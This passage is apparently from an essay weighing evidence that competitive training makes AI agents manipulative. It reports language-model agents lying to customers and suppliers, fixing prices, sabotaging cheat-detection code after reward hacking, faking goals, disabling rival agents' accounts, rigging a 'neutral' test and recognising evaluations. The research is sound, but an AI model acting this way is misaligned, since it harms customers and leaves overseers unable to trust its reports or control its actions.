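Suppose one player buries a prize on the left or the right each day. The other digs on whichever side has been used more often so far, or on the left if the two are tied. If the first player chooses sides by tossing a coin, it keeps the prize half the time, and no other fixed odds do better in the long run. If it alternates, starting on the right, it keeps the prize every day, so the deception bonus over the coin toss is half a prize per day. A digger that tracked the order of past burials would notice the pattern within a week.

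Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best possible deception against a standard learner of this kind is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every game. This offers limited protection, since a deception can benefit the deceiver without being the best possible one. They also give an approximate method for learning to deceive an opponent whose rule for counting past moves is unknown.

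Agents can also exploit a predictable partner without sending any false signal. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers first trained agents to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a variety of simple opponents, until the agents could work out during a game whom they were facing and adapt. They then trained new agents against one of these adaptable players. The new agents learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough that the partner's best response is to cooperate more, while keeping the larger share of the payoff.

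When two extortionists met, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Agents that trained only against another learner, rather than a variety of opponents, ended up defecting. This complicates both sides of the argument about AI, because training among adaptable rivals taught agents to manipulate, as Ngo would expect, but the manipulation helped lead them to cooperate.

### Habits or motives?

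Premise 4 is that motives formed among rivals survive later training, and these experiments provide very little evidence about it. A robot with thirty fixed numbers and a memory that fades within seconds can't have long-term motives. The robot researchers also didn't move their misleading robots to a task that rewarded honesty and watch how long the old behaviour lasted. OpenAI did move its hide-and-seek agents to new tasks, but it measured their skills rather than their motives.

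One result does show that early behaviour can last. In the colonies of identical robots selected as groups, eight populations had settled on lighting up near the poison. Lighting up near the food worked better (an average score of 260, against 197), but none of the eight switched during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have confused companions that still responded in the old way.

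The old signal therefore persisted because of what the other robots did, and it could persist without any robot preferring it. Four populations did switch where robots used the poison signal much less, in about 20% of their encounters with poison instead of 82%. An AI agent might likewise keep lying because its partners expect lies, and stop once it has different partners. The kind of drive for power Ngo describes should persist even with different partners.

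Even in much larger models, deceit can depend heavily on the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that every model almost never broke its commitments in some games and almost always broke them in others.

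## Does competitive training make language models more manipulative?

The robots and the hide-and-seek agents started from random weights and had to discover everything they did to each other. A language model is first pretrained to predict large amounts of mostly human text, which includes confidence tricks and sales pitches, along with contracts, apologies and advice on how to spot a liar. If developers then train the model through competition, that training may only need to select among strategies that people have already invented.

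### What pretraining changes

An animal population adapts to a new danger much faster if some members already carry a useful gene than if it has to wait for a helpful mutation. How common a behaviour is at the start can matter even more in training, because under the basic policy gradient, rare behaviour spreads very slowly even when it earns more reward. A pretrained model that already exaggerates in one negotiation out of ten might therefore need little competition before it lies habitually. But its pretraining text also describes people who keep their word, so training that rewards honest dealing could work just as quickly.

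Language models could deceive before developers were known to train them against rivals. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Thilo Hagendorff gave models short written scenarios. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the model must choose how to protect it. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose to mislead in about 99% of the simple scenarios. In harder ones, where the other person expected a lie, it did so about 71% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. The scenarios gave the model a good reason to deceive, so the results show that it could but are little evidence of how inclined it was to do so.

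Newer models have more of this capacity, perhaps more than current tests can measure. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a version of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. On a test of running influence campaigns, this version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

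A language model can know about deceit without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a model makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so the model could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warns it that a scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic thinks that language models have "inherited the content" of human social history but not necessarily the disposition it produced in people, since our ancestors lost food, mates or allies if they trusted everyone, while language models have only the written record of such losses.

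Language models also train in the opposite order to the imaginary agents in Ngo's argument that early motives persist. Those agents compete first and learn a job later, whereas a language model learns from human text first and competes late, if at all. If the longest and earliest phase leaves the most lasting motives, the tendencies a model picks up from human text should outlast any it learns by competing.

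A lie by a competitively trained language model is weak evidence that the training made it more manipulative, because the model might have lied anyway. Comparing a model before and after competitive training, or comparing versions trained with and without it, gives better evidence.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) made the first kind of comparison in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models write sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members compared versions of each message, and training made the models more likely to write like the versions the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict what audience members thought of each version.

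| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in what the models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models produced these misleading messages even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The percentage increases don't show how common the messages were. A 188.6% rise could take disinformation from 2% of posts to about 6%, or from 20% to about 58%.

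It may seem odd that such small gains with the audience came with larger changes in honesty, but a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model exaggerates in 10% of its pitches, and buyers prefer an exaggerated pitch to an honest one 60% of the time. The model writes pitches in pairs, and training makes its next batch resemble the winners. If *x* is the share of exaggerated pitches, the next share is

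*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches exaggerate, and the second covers pairs in which only one does and it wins. The share of pitches that exaggerate rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round and to about 43% after ten. The trained model would beat its original version only about 53% of the time, because buyers only mildly prefer exaggeration and many pairs contain two honest pitches. These figures are invented, but they show that a large increase in exaggeration can bring only a small commercial benefit.

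El and Zou's simulations also left out reputation, which keeps deceit in check among animals and people. A real customer who buys a disappointing product may stop trusting the seller and warn others. The simulated customers judged only the message, so a false claim couldn't damage the model's reputation. A longer simulation, in which buyers received the products and returned to the market, might have rewarded honesty more.

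The experiment is good evidence that models become less truthful when training rewards them for winning over an audience that can't check what they say, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. A single model trained to please the same audience, without competitors, might have learned to exaggerate just as much. To separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeking approval, researchers would have to train one group of models to beat other sellers and another to reach a fixed level of approval.

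### Learning to reason from poker

The argument from human evolution also predicts that rivals make agents more capable, and *SPIRAL* (2025) provides some support for this in language models. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on text-based zero-sum games. After training on a simplified form of poker alone, the model improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, although it had practised neither. It also did better than a version trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. *SPIRAL* attributes the improvement to general habits, such as calculating expected values and considering cases one at a time.

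OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned much less that transferred to other tasks. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. The poker model already had extensive language and arithmetic skills that applied to other tasks, and self-play could make it use them more carefully. Developers also improve reasoning without rivals, by training a single model on problems with known answers.

The poker game in question, Kuhn poker, has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot, gets one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose your opponent holds the queen and you bet. There are now three chips in the pot, and your opponent must add one to see your card. If a fraction *p* of your bets are bluffs with the jack, your opponent's average gain from calling is

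3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is above 1/4. If you bluff more often than that, your opponent should always call. If you bluff less often, your opponent should always fold, and you win nothing extra with the king. The balanced solution is to bluff in one bet out of four.

A good player's bets therefore come close to Whiten and Byrne's definition of tactical deception, which requires misleading uses of a signal to be rarer than honest ones. However, both players know that the rules allow bluffing. A model could learn to bluff at cards without becoming less truthful in a conversation about someone's medical results. *SPIRAL* measured the model's reasoning outside the game but doesn't show whether its honesty changed.

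### Liars with vending machines

Commercial models provide a less controlled comparison. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation made by the startup Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, competitors are identified to each model as AI systems, but they appear under human names that don't show which model is which.

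Vending-Bench tests models but doesn't train them, so their weights don't change while they play. Their behavior must come from their earlier training, their instructions and what happens during the simulated year. The instructions can make the competition look like a fight for survival. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down models that earned too little.

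Claude Opus 4.6 set a profit record on Vending-Bench 2 with a balance of $8,017.59, partly through dishonesty. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and that it deceived suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism reports that it formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also behaved deceptively and tried to gain power over competitors.

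Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a partial explanation. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no examples of the earlier deception or power-seeking. But the model still fixed prices, though less often, and frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

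Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At a lower setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. The training that made Opus 4.7 less honest had apparently also made it harder to fool, which is roughly what an arms race would produce. But greater honesty and gullibility probably explain only part of Opus 4.8's lower profit. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that it ran out of memory more often and lost track of its business.

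Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, so the comparison can't show which one caused the dishonesty. Opus 4.7 might have learned to pursue profit at customers' expense from business training, or to treat everyone as an opponent from training among hostile agents. Separating these possibilities would take four versions of one model: one with both kinds of training, one with only business training, one with only adversarial training, and one with neither. Opus 4.7 had both and Opus 4.8 had neither, but the two models may differ in other ways too. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the adversarial agents were learning, so they may have been scripted, with no arms race.

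Later models complicate the story further.

| Models | Deception and attempts to control competitors | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Lied about refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it | Yes, more often than Opus 4.8 |
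| Opus 5 | Invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces | Yes |

The evidence for this partial return is suggestive but comes from few simulations. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 additional business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models had the same underlying tendency, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because the proportion of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

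The result for Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which also reports that OpenAI's model broke 2 truces and the Chinese model Kimi broke 1. We can't say which model was least reliable without knowing how many truces each one made, because a model that made fewer truces had fewer to break.

Dishonesty wasn't necessary for winning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, yet it finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. In July 2026, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. There have been few contests, but they don't suggest that good competitors are necessarily manipulative. Differences in how companies train their models may matter more than the presence of rivals, which all the models in a given contest faced equally.

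### Was CICERO honest?

CICERO, an AI system that researchers at Meta presented in 2022, is an older case that shows how hard it is to trace a lie to its source. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. No agreement is binding, so players can promise support and attack instead. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

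Meta said that CICERO was largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. The system first planned moves for itself and its partner, then generated messages that fit the plan. One of its developers said that it was designed never to backstab anyone intentionally, since its messages matched its plan at the time, but that it sometimes changed that plan afterwards.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. This looks planned from the start and is hard to explain as a change of mind. In another game, a technical failure interrupted CICERO for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the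 phone with its girlfriend.

The North Sea example undermines Meta's general claim of honesty, but neither example shows that competition taught CICERO to lie. CICERO used self-play to improve its choice of moves, while its language model learned to write messages by training on tens of thousands of human games, many of them full of false promises. CICERO was almost certainly imitating human players when it invented the girlfriend, because she gave it no obvious advantage in the game. Competition may have affected the messages indirectly, since CICERO filtered out some that would have weakened its position. Measuring that effect would require comparing CICERO with a version that used the same language model but planned its moves without self-play.

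### Deceit without competitive training

Premise 3 matters much less if training without rivals produces equally deceptive models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make a program exit early so that failed tests looked like passes.

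When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. Asked to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to have better goals than those in its private reasoning. The model had no competing agent, and nobody had rewarded the sabotage or pretence.

The experiment also bears on premise 5, that training on limited tasks is safer. Fixing a small program is a limited task, but the scoring could still reward deceit. Like El and Zou's sellers, the cheating model had a judge it could satisfy without doing honest work.

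Agents can also start fighting because of the instructions they receive. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems*, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to convert a piece of software from Python, each to a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs.

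Some of the sabotage was deceptive. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as another copy's program so that the other copy would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 disguised a destructive script as a system health monitor. Since Opus 4.8 had not received the business and adversarial training, that training can't be necessary for this kind of deceit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the models had other experience of rivals in training, so competitive training may still have contributed. The experiment does show that conflicting goals can bring out deceit during a task without further changes to the weights.

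Anthropic ran 120 episodes of these fights for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or without a settlement. Some Mythos copies locked out their opponents before negotiating, so greater ability didn't simply make the models more peaceful. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to test all three versions and keep the fastest. The copy working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to appear to be choosing a measure that suited it.

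Cooperation also carries risks. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list. A designer who looked only for hostility between the agents would have missed the harm to customers.

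OpenAI reportedly links some unsanctioned coordination among its agents in 2026 to training that rewarded subagents for working together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned attack methods from a shared message board, and says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. This is a larger-scale example of the problem with joint reward, which gives agents a reason to help each other but no reason to protect anyone outside the group.

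### Does the dishonesty outlast the competition?

Premise 4 requires a manipulative motive that forms during competition, appears even when the model has no rivals, and survives training intended to remove it, so a model that lies to win is not enough.

El and Zou's results don't meet that standard, because they measured misleading messages in the same kinds of contest that the models had trained for. The models sent these messages even when explicitly instructed to be truthful, which shows that the effect was fairly robust. But an instruction doesn't change the weights, and premise 4 is about what happens when developers change them. The poker model's reasoning did carry over to new tasks, so what a model learns from self-play can apply well beyond the game. That doesn't show whether a tendency to mislead people would carry over in the same way.

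The improvement in honesty from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 also can't show whether dishonesty would have persisted through further training, because Anthropic left out the training that had contributed to it rather than training a dishonest model to be honest. Opus 4.8 was also much better than earlier models at reporting flaws in code, a task with no competitor. That would fit a broad tendency toward dishonesty that disappeared along with the business training, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the better reporting to dropping that training, and other differences in training could explain it.

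Opus 5 is the clearest sign that the behaviour depends on the setting. TechFeed notes that Anthropic rated it the least deceptive of its recent models only days before the report of its conduct in the Arena. Opus 5 may usually be honest and lie mainly when it can profit from lying, or Anthropic's tests may have missed a more general tendency to deceive. The first explanation fits the evidence on humans, who also lie more when the rewards are high and the chance of detection is low.

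Fable 5 was also selective, in that it lied to a supplier and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that it avoided the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect. The model described its plan to make a competitor dependent on it as a way to profit, though the plan looks like power-seeking. The kind of drive for power that Ngo predicts should also appear when controlling others brings no profit. Vending-Bench can't test for that because profit is the only goal it sets.

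Several of these models also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because it expected to be punished in the simulation, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that treats the Arena as a game might behave better with real customers, or worse if it expects nobody to be checking. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, so its good behaviour in a test doesn't reliably predict how it will behave elsewhere.

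The best evidence that bad behaviour can persist comes from the reward-hacking study, which involved no rivals. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This is close to the outcome Ngo feared for his chief executive, because the developers would see good conduct in the situations they had trained for and might assume it was general. But it doesn't establish Ngo's explanation that the model is protecting a hidden goal. Safety training may have changed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in other tasks.

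In the same study, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the model's tendencies depended on whether it had been told that cheating was acceptable, as well as on whether cheating worked. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. This would avoid the problem, but developers can't easily remove every reward for bluffing from a bargaining game.

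If permission has the same effect on competitive training, a model that learns to bluff in a game where everyone expects bluffing may stay honest elsewhere. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bargaining game, tell only one that bluffing is part of the game, and compare how honestly they report their own mistakes in unrelated work.
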